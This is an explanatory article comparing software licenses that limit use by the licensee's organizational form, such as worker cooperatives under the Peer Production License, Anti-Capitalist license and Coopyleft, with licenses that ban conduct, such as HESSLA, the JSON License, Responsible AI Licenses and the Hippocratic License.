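# Licenses that restrict software use according to the licensee's organizational form

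## What does it mean for a license to depend on who the user is?

A software license is the permission that the owner of a program's copyright gives other people to copy, change or share it. Most public licenses for source code (the human-readable text of a program) give everybody the same permission. A smaller group gives permission only to certain kinds of organization, such as nonprofits, companies below a revenue limit, or worker cooperatives, which are businesses that their workers own and control, usually with one vote each. Another group gives everybody permission but forbids certain uses, such as surveillance. AI developers now apply both kinds of restrictions to their models.

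### Permission with terms attached

People need permission to copy, modify or distribute a program because copyright is automatic. Most countries treat a program as a literary work and give whoever writes it, or the writer's employer, the exclusive right to do these things. The copyright holder keeps that right even after posting the code on a public website. The code-hosting site GitHub warns in its guide *No License* that anyone else who copies, distributes or modifies an unlicensed work risks takedowns or litigation. When several people contribute to a project, each holds copyright in a part, so even the person who started it needs the others' permission.

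The owner can attach terms to the permission. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) describes a license as having four parts: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who receives the permission, a description of the work, and restrictions. The restrictions can concern place, time, conduct, payment or redistribution. Ordinary commercial licenses already contain many restrictions, such as limiting a program to a customer's internal use or to particular countries. A license that only cooperatives can use, or one that forbids surveillance, applies the same long-standing technique for an unusual purpose.

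Open-source licenses let anyone use, change and redistribute code for any purpose. Permissive ones, such as the MIT license, require little more than credit to the author. Copyleft ones, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same license and include the source code. Source-available software is code that the public can read but can use only under narrower terms, such as a ban on selling it.

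The valuable part of an AI model is usually its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, under whatever license its developer chose. With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send it requests. OpenAI first offered its language model GPT-3 this way. The provider can check who its customers are and cut them off, whereas a licensor whose work is already on someone else's computer can rely only on the license.

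### Who the licensee is, and what the licensee does

An organizational condition makes permission depend on what kind of organization the licensee is. *The Anti-Capitalist Software License*, written for programmers who want to keep corporations from using their software, allows a business with owners to qualify only if "all owners are workers and all workers are owners", with equal shares or equal votes. A use restriction, by contrast, forbids certain uses whoever the licensee is. For example, a 2002 license from the hacker group Hacktivismo prohibits, among other things, "any surveillance, espionage, or monitoring of individuals".

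These terms can lead to opposite results for the same licensee. Suppose a cooperative of ten programmers, who share the profit and have one vote each, builds software that landlords use to track their tenants. The cooperative meets the ownership condition but breaks the ban on surveillance. (Its clients have to be private, because the Anti-Capitalist license also excludes anyone working for the police or the military.) A hospital owned by outside investors that uses the program to schedule operations fails the ownership condition, because its nurses and surgeons do not own it, but no restriction in Hacktivismo's license covers scheduling. Use restrictions are hard to draft, however. The phrase "monitoring of individuals" might cover a heart monitor, and read literally it describes much of the work of an intensive-care ward.

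The difference also affects what a licensor has to find out. Ownership and voting rights usually appear in registers or bylaws, and a licensor who deals with customers directly can ask for these documents before supplying the software, though nobody normally checks them when anyone can download it. Uses come later and are mostly hidden from the licensor. Hacktivismo's drafters imagined U.S. law enforcement building a secret surveillance program from copyleft code licensed under the GPL. In their example, nobody outside could compare the two programs and establish the breach as long as the new source stayed secret.

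Hacktivismo also barred any government or other institution with a policy or practice of violating human rights from using the program for any purpose. A ministry that tortures prisoners may not use it even to run its payroll. This term restricts who may use the software, but the restriction depends on the user's record rather than its structure.

Drafters of organizational conditions in the narrower sense have worked with about six attributes:

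- Legal form. The Anti-Capitalist license admits nonprofits and educational institutions as such.
- Distribution of profit. Other organizations qualify under that license only if they seek shared profit for all their members.
- Voting rights, usually one equal vote for each worker.
- Revenue, or some other measure of size. Meta's licenses for its Llama models count users: a company with more than 700 million a month needs separate permission.
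- Ownership, where the licensor excludes companies that belong to owners in particular countries, even if the companies themselves operate elsewhere.
- Location. Hacktivismo, with an eye to U.S. export law, prohibited people who got its software directly from the group from exporting it to seven countries, among them Cuba, Iran and North Korea, or to their nationals.

### From HESSLA to the first AI licenses

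Hacktivismo announced the Hacktivismo Enhanced-Source Software License Agreement (HESSLA) on November 25, 2002. The group developed software for people living under censorship and did not want governments to turn it against them. In its press release, *License To Chill* (2002), the group stressed that it would act if a private citizen broke the terms, and that users could sue as well if a government did. By using the software, a government would also waive sovereign immunity, which normally shields states from lawsuits in other countries' courts.

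Hacktivismo had to base part of this on contract law. Copyright lets an owner control copying, but U.S. law exempts the copy a computer makes to run a program, so the owner may have no control over mere use. The drafters therefore treated any use as acceptance of a contract and forbade licensees to pass a copy to anyone who had not accepted it.

Hacktivismo argued that HESSLA's terms did not depart far from copyleft. It said the GPL also grants permission in exchange for a promise and discriminates against one activity, turning shared code into a closed product. The GNU Project, the free-software effort behind the GPL, disagreed. In its view, HESSLA is not a free software license because it restricts the jobs for which people can use a program, and the programmers most likely to sympathize with its goals cannot contribute without violating their own principles. Hacktivismo had anticipated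 some of this difficulty and advised other authors to use the GPL in most cases, unless they had a special reason not to.

In the same year, the programmer Douglas Crockford released software under *The JSON License* (2002), which is the MIT license with one extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Crockford later explained that, with the war on terror just begun and the president going after evildoers, he felt he should do his part. In *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, Fontana (2017), a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, still could not tell whether the sentence was a joke, a political statement or both.

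The sentence caused trouble because many programs depended on Crockford's tools. Meeker (2019), in *Good and not Evil*, recalls years of questions from legal clients about what to do with it. Crockford refused many requests to change the license, though according to Fontana he boasted of having allowed IBM and "its customers, partners, and minions, to use JSLint for evil" (JSLint checks code). In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects, prohibited new uses of the license in its projects. It gave some projects that already relied on code under the license several months to replace it.

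Matthew Garrett, a developer who blogs as mjg59 (2019), observed that the meanings of "Good" and "Evil" are so unclear that it is hard to determine whether the license achieved its aims. Its documented effect was on cautious users with lawyers, who were probably not the people Crockford meant to restrict.

The two licenses of 2002 mainly concerned what people did with software. *Copyfarleft, Copyjustright and the Iron Law of Copyright Earnings* (Kleiner, 2007) proposed dividing users by how they organize their work. Dmytri Kleiner, a co-founder of a worker-owned telephone company, started from the economist David Ricardo's claim that workers without property earn only enough to live on. He argued that artists are in the same position because they have to sign over their copyrights before the rights are worth much. In 1994, he noted, the median payment from Britain's Performing Right Society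 to copyright holders was £84. He thought copyleft did not solve this problem. Companies pay programmers to write free software because they use it in their business, and they keep most of the value, but they have no similar reason to pay for songs or novels that anyone may copy.

Kleiner proposed a remedy called copyfarleft, a license with "different rules for different classes". A worker-owned printing cooperative could reproduce and sell a work freely, while a privately owned publisher would have no free access. He thought the common "noncommercial" clause made the wrong distinction, since it stops the cooperative from selling copies but still lets the publisher make a deal with the author.

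Kleiner's argument is weakest where it relies on Ricardo. Real wages have risen a great deal since the early nineteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with Kleiner's view that rents and prices take back whatever workers gain. But someone can support the licensing proposal, which gives cooperatives free use of things their competitors must pay for, without holding any particular theory of wages. Kleiner later co-wrote the Peer Production License as a model of copyfarleft, and the Anti-Capitalist license applies a similar idea to software.

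Use restrictions made a comeback around 2019. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights, gave rise to what its supporters call the ethical-source movement. In January 2019, AI researchers in the RAIL Initiative released their first prototypes of Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), which list forbidden uses of a model, code or data. Contractor and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the initiative, argued for such licenses because companies were publishing ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce, and legislation was slow. Some developers had responded by withholding parts of their work, as OpenAI did with its early model GPT-2. The group argued that a license would let a developer publish and still object to some uses.

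McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that roughly 40,000 software and model repositories were under RAILs by the end of 2023. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), the share of models with these licenses rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022, partly because major developers adopted them. These figures do not measure how many people read the terms or followed them.

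### What the drafters wanted

The people behind these licenses had different goals. If a large company decides that it cannot comply with a license and uses a different program, some of them might consider that a success and others a failure.

This may achieve very little for drafters who want to prevent harm, like Hacktivismo or the RAIL Initiative. If the company meant to spy on people and the other program is just as good, the company will use that program instead. The license helps only where substitutes are worse, more expensive or unavailable.

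A volunteer who chooses the Anti-Capitalist license to avoid "contributing free labor to corporations" achieves that aim at once, whatever companies do next. The license also aims to give cooperatives and similar groups an advantage over capitalist firms. This is harder, because the program must be good enough that companies are worse off without it, and cooperatives must use it. The explanation that comes with *The Anti-Capitalist Software License* also describes it partly as a way to state the politics of one's code, which a license can do even if no company changes its behavior.

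Businesses that restrict their source code often want to protect revenue. In 2018 the database company Redis Labs moved some of its modules to terms that prevent others from selling the software. Such a licensor would rather have a large company buy a commercial license. If the company permanently stops using the software instead, the licensor loses a sale, but the company is not competing by selling the licensor's own product.

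National security is the hardest purpose for these licenses to serve. If a licensor excludes companies by country or ownership to keep a capability from a rival state, the licensor gains little from the compliance of a hundred companies once one excluded party obtains a working copy.

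## How do cooperative-only licenses decide who qualifies?

To favor worker-owned businesses, as Kleiner proposed, a license has to define them. The definitions in licenses written since then mostly give the same result for a large company with outside shareholders, but different results for cooperatives that save part of their profit, nonprofits that charge for their services, and people who work alone.

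### The Peer Production License and its descendants

Kleiner wrote the Peer Production License with the barrister John Magyar. They based it on a standard Creative Commons license for text, music and pictures, which lets people share and adapt a work for noncommercial purposes. According to SPDX's license catalog entry, *Peer Production License*, the most notable additions are sections 4(c) and 4(d).

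Section 4(b) keeps the noncommercial rule, which forbids uses "primarily intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or private monetary compensation". Swapping files without payment does not count as such a use, and a schoolteacher can photocopy the work for a class. Section 4(c) makes an exception for a "worker-owned business or worker-owned collective" that distributes "all financial gain, surplus, profits and benefits" among its worker-owners. Section 4(d) forbids any use, even one that earns no money, by a privately owned and managed business, such as a publishing company, that seeks profit from the labor of wage earners.

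Eligibility under the license depends on who owns a business and how it distributes profit. The license contains nine definitions but none for "worker-owned", so a reader cannot tell whether every worker has to be an owner, whether a majority is enough, or whether the owners need equal votes. Read literally, section 4(d) also excludes some of the businesses that 4(c) admits, because worker cooperatives are private businesses too and many pay their members wages. Kleiner and Magyar presumably meant 4(d) to cover firms in which the owners and the workers are different people.

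Even supporters describe the terms imprecisely. P2P Foundation's *Peer Production License*, a wiki page from a group that promotes shared production, describes the license as open to nonprofits as well as cooperatives, but the legal text has no exception for nonprofits. A charity can use the work noncommercially, as most people can, but it cannot sell copies for gain unless its workers own it and receive the proceeds, which is largely incompatible with being a charity.

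According to the same page, Kleiner does not recommend the license for things people use to produce other things. He would put those under ordinary copyleft and accept that large companies will benefit from them. Most software arguably fits this description, but programmers adapted the license anyway.

Their main adaptation is the Cooperative Software License, credited to Jaidyn L. on lynnesbian.space, an unofficial mirror of the text. The copy in Moonside Games' *Cooperative Software License* (2019) covers a programming library called encompass-cs. It requires licensees to provide the source code, even when they only run the program as a web service. The commercial test now applies to surplus "after tax", so cooperatives can pay tax without breaking the license. A new item prohibits anyone from using the software as a proxy for a business that does not qualify.

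The revision introduced an error into the list of requirements, which asks the licensee to satisfy "any of the following" but joins its first two items with "and". If any one item is enough, a worker-owned business qualifies whatever it does with its profit, but if the first two are both required, it must also pay out all of its profit. The proxy item refers to worker-owned businesses as "elaborated" by the profit rule, which suggests that the drafter meant both to be required.

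The Cooperative Non-Violent Public License removes the word "any" and loosens the profit rule slightly. Version 7, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Cooperative Non-Violent Public License v7*, lets worker-owners set aside a fixed amount for community projects if they all agreed to this beforehand. A cooperative could use this money to build a playground, but apparently not to buy its own delivery van.

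This license also restricts how the software is used, so even a worker cooperative that qualifies may not use it for war, incarceration, oil extraction or tracking people for financial gain. Its longer text mistakenly repeats the definition of a network service, word for word, as the definition of "discriminate". As written, the ban on discrimination therefore applies to serving information to users over the internet.

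### The Anti-Capitalist license and Coopyleft

*The Anti-Capitalist Software License*, now at version 1.4, is much shorter and has no separate rule for noncommercial use. Condition 2 admits individuals "laboring for themselves", nonprofits, educational institutions, and profit-sharing organizations that let non-members "set the cost of their labor". Condition 3 requires owners and workers to be the same people, on equal terms, and condition 4 excludes police and military work.

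Users who meet these conditions can sell the software or build it into a closed product without publishing any code. No one else may use it, even for minor internal tasks. Eligibility depends on the type of organization and who owns it. The license requires a cooperative to seek profit for all its members but does not otherwise regulate what it does with that profit.

The license does not define "worker", "owner" or "non-profit". Many cooperatives hire people on probation before offering them membership. If the ten programmers in the earlier example, who share ownership equally, hired an eleventh for a six-month trial, they might stop qualifying because one worker would not be an owner. The text also supports treating the newcomer as one of the non-members in condition 2, provided that the newcomer had set the price of the work.

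Nonprofits qualify more easily than companies. A nonprofit hospital can employ 5,000 people who have no vote and still qualify, while a company with two owners and one employee does not. The license treats nonprofit status as a sign of acceptable conduct, but it is doubtful that legal form reliably indicates conduct.

The remaining license, Coopyleft, comes from CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle-courier cooperatives that develops software for ordering meals and dispatching riders. In *Coop Software License*, a discussion on a forum for technology cooperatives, a CoopCycle member recalls that the group first used the Peer Production License but found it a poor fit for software. It then modified the AGPL, a copyleft license that also requires people who run a modified program as an online service to share its source code. The additions are in article 3, on commercial use. CoopCycle's slides,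 *Valorising digital commons through an IP license*, trace the definition of commercial use to an agreement between Creative Commons and SACEM, the French music royalty society.

The README of CoopCycle's code repository (CoopCycle, 2016) sets two conditions for licensees under its Coopyleft license. They must meet the criteria for a social-economy enterprise and use "a cooperative model in which workers are employees". "Social economy" is the European term for cooperatives, associations, mutual societies and similar organizations. Coopyleft takes its definition of a social-economy enterprise from national law, a 2011 European Commission communication or, by default, a French law of July 31, 2014. The drafters therefore didn't have to write their own definition, but a small cooperative may have to read French legislation to find out whether it qualifies.

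Coopyleft treats wage labor in almost the opposite way to the Peer Production License. Kleiner and Magyar used wage labor to identify the businesses they wanted to exclude. CoopCycle's founders saw an employment contract as a protection, because they were reacting to platforms such as Deliveroo, whose riders worked as independent contractors without a minimum wage or paid leave. *Un bien commun*, an earlier CoopCycle statement of the terms, also accepted couriers who work through an umbrella company that formally employs them.

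CoopCycle's accounts differ on whether noncommercial users must meet its criteria. Its question-and-answer page, *Coopyleft*, says that anyone can install the software and use it freely, and that the criteria apply to commercial use. Its home page, *Empowering Riders, Redefining Delivery*, says that only cooperative or nonprofit projects can use the software. The difference hardly matters to courier businesses, which are all commercial, but it would matter to a university that wanted to study the dispatch algorithm.

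### Six organizations and four licenses

Suppose someone writes a program for scheduling staff, and six organizations want to use it in their ordinary work. One is a worker cooperative, where every worker is a member with one vote and the members put half of each year's surplus in reserve. Another is a consumer cooperative, which is owned by its shoppers and employs its cashiers. A third is a hospital that charges its patients. The answers about who qualifies under Coopyleft follow CoopCycle's own summaries of the license's conditions.

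| Organization | Peer Production License | Cooperative Software License | Anti-Capitalist License 1.4 | Coopyleft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker cooperative with a reserve | No: it does not distribute all its surplus | No if the items are cumulative; yes if "any" one is enough | Yes | Yes, if its workers are employees and it meets the social-economy criteria |
| Consumer cooperative with employees | No: its workers do not own it | No | No: its owners are not its workers | Probably: it is a cooperative, and its workers are employees |
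| Nonprofit hospital | Only if charging patients is noncommercial | Same doubt | Yes, unless it works for the police or military | Unclear: CoopCycle admits associations but also requires a cooperative model |
| Freelancer | Probably, as a worker-owned business of one | Probably, but not on behalf of an ordinary company | Yes | No |
| State university | Yes for teaching; no for commercial work | Same | Yes, unless military research or a campus police force disqualifies it | Noncommercial use only, if CoopCycle allows that to everyone |
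| Company converting to a cooperative | No, not even noncommercially | Same | Not until every worker is an equal owner | Not under the license alone; the federation allows up to four years |

A consumer cooperative does not qualify under three of the licenses because its owners do not work there. It probably qualifies under Coopyleft, whose two conditions do not mention worker ownership, although CoopCycle's repository is labeled "Only for worker-owned business." A supermarket owned by a few thousand shoppers, with poorly paid cashiers, might therefore qualify under Coopyleft more easily than two self-employed couriers who share their earnings equally.

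The word "commercial" makes it unclear whether a hospital qualifies if it charges patients only to cover its costs. The French legal scholar Bernault (2017) points out in *« Licences réciproques » et droit d’auteur* that a general ban on commercial use also affects associations that charge only enough to cover their expenses. Bernault sees the same uncertainty in the Peer Production License, which inherited the ban.

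Whether a freelancer can use software under the Cooperative Software License depends on the client. A self-employed designer could use the program to plan a week's work, but running it for a bank could violate the license's rule against proxies. The Peer Production License has no rule against proxies, though the bank would still need permission for its own use of the licensed work.

A company converting to a cooperative is in the worst position, although the drafters presumably want more companies to convert. The first three licenses include no grace period, so the company would have to use other software until the conversion was complete and then switch. CoopCycle has a rule that addresses this, but it is a condition of the federation, so a company that downloads the code without ever contacting CoopCycle cannot rely on it.

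### The problem of the reserve

Bernault's main example is the *société coopérative de production* (SCOP), the French worker cooperative. French law requires a SCOP to allocate at least 25% of its operating surplus to its employees as a whole, but the Peer Production License requires a commercial user to distribute everything. Bernault concludes that a SCOP isn't guaranteed to be able to use a work commercially under the license, although it is about as close as any French legal form to Kleiner's printing cooperative.

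A SCOP with a surplus of €100,000 could lawfully share €25,000 among its staff and keep much of the rest for new equipment, but it would then fail the license's test by a wide margin. Even the €25,000 may be a problem, because the law gives this share to all employees, including those who are not yet members, whereas the license requires distribution among the worker-owners.

Coopyleft, the license for CoopCycle's software, uses French social-economy law by default. As Bernault summarizes it, an enterprise qualifies under that law if it has a purpose other than sharing profit, governs itself democratically, and devotes most of its profit to maintaining or developing the business. The Peer Production License, which CoopCycle used first, requires a business to distribute its whole surplus. On its face, a profitable cooperative cannot meet both requirements, so one that qualifies for CoopCycle's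 software under French law would be disqualified under the earlier license.

Requiring full distribution of profit stops a firm from calling itself worker-owned while its profit accumulates in an account that never benefits the workers. But cooperatives also need reserves to get through a bad winter or replace a van without borrowing, since they cannot raise money by selling control to investors. A clause requiring that only workers receive any profit would have prevented absentee owners from profiting while still allowing cooperatives to keep reserves.

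Belshaw's *Surplus value must be distributed by and among the workers* translates a Spanish "Non-Capitalist" clause that admits nonprofits as well as cooperatives and self-managed workers' organizations. The clause also requires that workers distribute any surplus among themselves, a condition that fits nonprofits poorly. Belshaw suspects that some such licenses are closer to artistic expression, or a signal to one's own group, than to documents meant for a court.

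### Testing contribution, membership or limited profit

Miguel Said Vieira and Primavera De Filippi proposed judging organizations by their contributions instead of their form. Under their Commons Reciprocity License, anyone could use a work noncommercially, but only people who had already contributed to the shared pool of works could use it commercially, and only in proportion to their contributions. A worker cooperative would have to contribute to gain commercial rights, and a multinational could gain them the same way.

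Granting commercial rights in return for contributions requires a way to measure those contributions. Vieira and De Filippi considered a digital currency, with contributors receiving tokens that they could spend on commercial rights to other works in the pool. Bernault saw a risk that people would trade the tokens. A company could then buy tokens without contributing anything, much as it would buy an ordinary commercial license.

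FabLib, a draft license for open hardware that Bernault also describes, set a numerical standard for reciprocity. A contributor could earn up to 15 times the value of the resources it had put into the designs that year, and would owe 7% of anything above that limit. A workshop that contributed €2,000 could earn €30,000 without owing anything. If it earned €50,000, it would owe 7% of the extra €20,000, or €1,400. To apply the formula, somebody has to put a value on contributed work, such as an afternoon spent correcting a drawing. The draft named associations that could collect the money, but Bernault found it unclear whether they would pass it on or keep it.

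The FairShares association avoided these calculations by basing its license terms on membership. Members who take part in its work receive its materials under a Creative Commons license that allows commercial use and adaptation, as long as adaptations carry the same license. Outsiders receive the same materials under a stricter Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use and modified versions, though they can pay royalties for commercial rights. This is practical because the association already knows who its members are and both licenses are familiar. But the terms don't depend on how the licensee is organized, so a worker cooperative outside the association gets the same terms as any other outsider.

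Coopyright combines this switch with a test of the organization. Lionel Maurel, who helped design it for the French association La Coop des Communs, describes the December 2017 version in P2P Foundation's *Coopyright*. Active contributors get the permissive Creative Commons terms, and everyone else gets the strict ones by default. To count as active, a person has to pay membership dues and take part in a working group, and each group lists its active members once a year. Outside organizations can also use the permissive terms, without asking or paying, if they are nonprofit or limited-profit under their own country's law. Other commercial users need permission and may have to pay a fee.

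The limited-profit test answers Bernault's objection. French law treats SCOPs as limited-profit enterprises because of how they operate, so a SCOP that builds up a reserve qualifies. A nonprofit hospital would also qualify. A freelancer would normally have to become an active contributor, and the consumer cooperative would have to consult its national law. Maurel argues that organizations usually know their status already, because tax authorities use the same criterion.

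The definition varies by country, so a cooperative might qualify in France while a nearly identical one elsewhere does not. Maurel replies that Creative Commons licenses already depend on concepts, such as originality, whose meaning varies between legal systems, and that this affects how people interpret the licenses rather than whether they are valid. That seems right, but it is less helpful to a licensee in a country that has no legal category for limited profit. Maurel believes that most countries have one.

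Coopyright also does not work for software, because Creative Commons advises against using its licenses for programs. Maurel thought adapting software licenses along the same lines would not be difficult, but the work remained to be done. Coopyleft similarly refers to social-economy law, but also requires that workers be employees.

Bernault preferred that licenses refer to a label rather than decide for themselves who qualifies. A public body or a charter could award the label to organizations that support shared works, much as France recognizes labels for fair trade. Possible criteria came from a 2014 report to the French government, which suggested that companies spend at least 1% of their budgets on open projects and give employees a right to contribute to them. With a label, licensor and licensee would both know whether the licensee qualified before any use began. However, someone would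 have to run the scheme, and Bernault left open whether legislators should take it up.

### Adoption

Few projects use these licenses. LibreCybernetics' *awesome-copyfarleft* (2021), last updated in April 2023, lists nine. Five use the Anti-Capitalist license, among them an embroidery library and a Fortran package for solving differential equations. One uses the Cooperative Software License and one, CoopCycle, uses Coopyleft. The other two use a license that requires more code sharing but doesn't restrict which kinds of organization can use the software. The list is a volunteer's collection and surely misses some projects, but by comparison, tens of thousands of repositories were under Responsible AI Licenses by the end of 2023.

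The Peer Production License has had some use for books, which is closer to what its authors intended. The cooperative Guerrilla Translation applied it to a translation of David Bollier's *Think Like a Commoner*. In software, Rust Digger's *intent of licencing* describes a project that a cooperative maintains and offers under either the Peer Production License or the AGPL. A company can use the project under the AGPL without being worker-owned if it accepts the duty to share its changes.

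Some developers sympathetic to cooperative-only licenses have backed away from them. Moonside Games' *license* (2020), a proposed change to encompass-cs, would replace the project's 415-line license file with one of 19 lines. In 2021 the developers of Co-op Cloud, a system for hosting software, discussed which license would reserve profit-making for worker-owned or democratic businesses. One was happy with any license that Google's lawyers would ban. In *The licensing thread*, decentral1se (2021) eventually closed the discussion, citing a lack of energy: "We're just gonna GPL the world and move on." Their decision counts more against such licenses than a large company's refusal would, because they ran a project for cooperatives and wanted such a license to work.

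CoopCycle is the main exception. The federation began in 2017, after a delivery platform had gone bankrupt and while riders across Europe were protesting about their conditions. Its slides, from 2018 or later, list 22 local cooperatives, about 60 riders and a turnover of €1.2 million. *The Transformative Potential of Platform Cooperativism* (Papadimitropoulos and Malamidis, 2024), based on fieldwork in September 2022, gives the latest available count of 67 cooperatives in 10 countries. CoopCycle's home page names members but gives no total.

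The software is still in active development. Its developers published a new version in November 2026 and had made 2,242 changes to the code over the previous year. However, there were only 11 contributors in that year, and one programmer has written about 60% of all the changes since the project began. The federation pays its developers, so the work does not depend on attracting volunteers who like the license.

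Joining the federation costs €49 a month in the first year and then 2% of revenue from deliveries made through the platform. In CoopCycle's example, a cooperative with €5,000 in monthly revenue pays €100. If all 67 members were that size, the fees would bring in about €80,000 a year, which would not pay for many programmers. At the time of the fieldwork, members' contributions made up roughly half of the federation's income, and the rest came from grants and services.

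Each member of the CoopCycle federation has one vote. Groups that are not yet cooperatives can join if they commit to becoming one. Papadimitropoulos and Malamidis reported a two-year deadline for this, and CoopCycle now allows companies in transition up to four years. Someone has to check on progress and decide what to do when a company misses the deadline. The federation can do that because it deals with its members regularly, whereas a license file can only state the deadline.

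Maurel doubted in 2017 that licenses of this type had much of a future. The proposals had been around for years, but no one had adopted any on a significant scale, and it was hard even to name projects that used them. Maurel wondered whether there was a "design error" and attributed part of the delay to the difficulty of defining reciprocity in law. Maurel also doubted that any new license could establish itself when tools such as Creative Commons were already standards, which is why Coopyright reuses existing ones.

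CoopCycle had barely started at that point, and its supporters can now point to dozens of businesses that run on restricted software. They also reject the idea that a license is good if many people use it. CoopCycle says it excludes ordinary companies as a political choice, so that nobody can turn the code into another Uber. Papadimitropoulos and Malamidis argue that Coopyleft protects the shared software from companies that would profit from it without giving anything back, while members save money by sharing its development costs.

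The federation's growth answers part of Maurel's doubt by showing that a cooperative-only license can last for years and cover software that people rely on for their living. The evidence that the license caused this growth is weaker. One member told Papadimitropoulos and Malamidis that the software was the "flagship", but that cooperatives also got help with business models, new restaurants and customers. Their study draws on ten interviews within the federation and does not compare it with a similar group that used ordinary copyleft. Deliveroo and Uber Eats had their own software and little reason to want CoopCycle's. The companies that the license might realistically stop are small local start-ups, and no one has counted how many looked at the code and gave up because of article 3.

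## How does the Hippocratic License restrict use?

The cooperative licenses select users mainly by ownership and put few limits on how they use the software. The Hippocratic License, which Coraline Ada Ehmke started in September 2019, instead let anyone use the work, but not to violate human rights. Later drafters moved away from this design. The current version, 3.0, mostly regulates licensees' general conduct, including how they treat their own staff, and one optional clause sets a quota for workers on the board.

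### From one sentence to arbitration

It's FOSS's *The Great Open Source Divide* links the license to the No Tech for ICE campaign, which opposed technology companies' work for U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Like Crockford's JSON License, Ehmke's first version added one sentence to the MIT license. In ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v1.1*, the sentence bars using the software for "systems or activities that actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of others in violation of the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License* (2019) quotes wording without "other" before "individuals", which also covered harm users did to themselves.

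The Declaration gave courts a more specific standard than the word "Evil" did, but the licensor still had to prove that the user had knowingly done harm. When a company runs a program on its own servers, its customers receive no copy and may never see the license. Version 1.2 required such companies to forbid their customers the same harmful uses. It also added a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the license in force if a court strikes out one part.

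Version 2.0 replaced the sentence with two tests. It prohibited uses that broke any applicable law protecting human, labor, privacy or similar rights. It also stated the licensor's "express intent" that all use be consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for business. A licensor who heard of a violation could give the licensee 90 days to respond and another 90 to stop using the software.

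Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes software licenses, reviewed this text clause by clause in *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* (2020). Mitchell's main complaint was that the drafters took their ethical standards from broad declarations instead of writing rules. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration gives men and women the right to marry, and Mitchell asked whether a registry could then use the software to turn away same-sex couples. Article 24 gives everyone a right to rest and paid holidays, and it is hard to see what that requires of somebody running a program. Mitchell was just as dismayed by licenses that treat the cooperative form as a proxy for ethical behavior.

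Mitchell also found it unclear whether the principles were binding, because the license only "advised" licensees to consult them. The termination rules let the licensor act "in its discretion and without obligation", so a reader could not tell whether the two 90-day periods limited the licensor's power or merely described one way to use it. The license gave nobody the job of deciding whether a licensee's conduct complied. Since licensees could choose any later version published on the license's website, whoever controlled the site could loosen the terms for software already in circulation.

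Version 2.1 changed most of these passages. It dropped the option of later versions and the 90-day periods, and it made following the principles a duty. Disputes about them went to a single arbitrator under the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, and the documents were public unless both sides agreed otherwise. A licensee who refused to take part would lose the license. Licensees would also lose all rights if a court struck down the human rights terms and did not repair them. This discourages companies from challenging the terms in court, since a company that won could no longer use the software. Version 2.1 still relied on the same broad declarations.

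### What version 3.0 requires

The Organization for Ethical Source, a nonprofit that Ehmke co-founded, released version 3.0 in October 2021. Sameeul Haque, a lawyer at a partner organization, the Corporate Accountability Lab, wrote it in consultation with other lawyers, human rights specialists and open-source maintainers. In the Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0*, Haque explains that the legally strongest ethical licenses had been narrow, while the broad ones risked being unenforceable. Version 2.1 had also relied on documents written for governments, so Haque rewrote their principles as rules that a company or a private person could follow. Article 24, for example, became a duty to "allow for reasonable limitation of working hours and periodic holidays with pay".

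The license grants everyone free, worldwide copyright and patent rights, subject to "ongoing compliance" with its ethical standards. The full text, ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v3.0*, lists twelve prohibitions and two duties that apply without any optional clauses. Among other things, licensees may not kill unlawfully, use forced labor, torture, discriminate, detain people arbitrarily, take indigenous land without consent, or interfere with workers' right to organize. They must give equal pay for equal work and keep working hours reasonable. Most of the standards cite a source, usually the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of the two UN human rights covenants. The rule on organizing also cites a 1948 International Labour Organization convention.

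None of these fourteen standards mentions the software. Under the earlier versions, a mining company that drove people off their land could probably have used a mapping library to direct visitors to its head office, because that use harmed nobody. Under version 3.0, it may not use the library for any purpose. The Hacktivismo license had a similar rule for governments that violate human rights, and version 3.0 extends the idea to every licensee. Licensors no longer have to trace how their software was used, but they have to find out how a licensee treats people at every site and in every department.

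The ban on discrimination by age or nationality has no exceptions, so read literally it covers a shop that won't sell beer to a fifteen-year-old and an election office that lets only citizens vote. The GitHub user wesinator noticed that the last two prohibitions are joined by "and", which could mean that a licensee breaks the rule only by doing everything on the list. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, since it would allow a company to torture people if it didn't also interfere with their mail, but using "or" would have removed the doubt.

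Section 4 of the license is meant to give victims a right to sue. Under negligence law, as Haque summarizes it, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a legal duty and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. People who have no dealings with the company they blame often can't show that it owed them a duty. By accepting the license, the licensee voluntarily takes on a duty of care toward anyone its supply chain directly affects. The licensee breaches that duty if it, or a business earlier in the chain, violates the ethical standards.

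Suppose a clothing retailer uses a library under this license for the store finder on its website, and a mill that spins yarn for the retailer's clothes uses forced labor. Under the license's text, a mill worker could sue the retailer even if the retailer was not directly responsible, though a court might not honor this right. The license's definitions fit abuses by a factory better than abuses by a police contractor, whose victims do not make or buy anything, but the license also mentions "individuals and communities impacted by violations".

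A licensee who violates the standards has 30 days after being notified to remedy the violation or harm, or loses all rights under the license. That is enough time for a company to pay wages it owes, but some harms, such as a killing, cannot be remedied. If a court or other body with legal authority finds a violation, the rights end immediately. This rule could affect many ordinary companies, because a large employer that loses one discrimination case would have to stop using the software that day.

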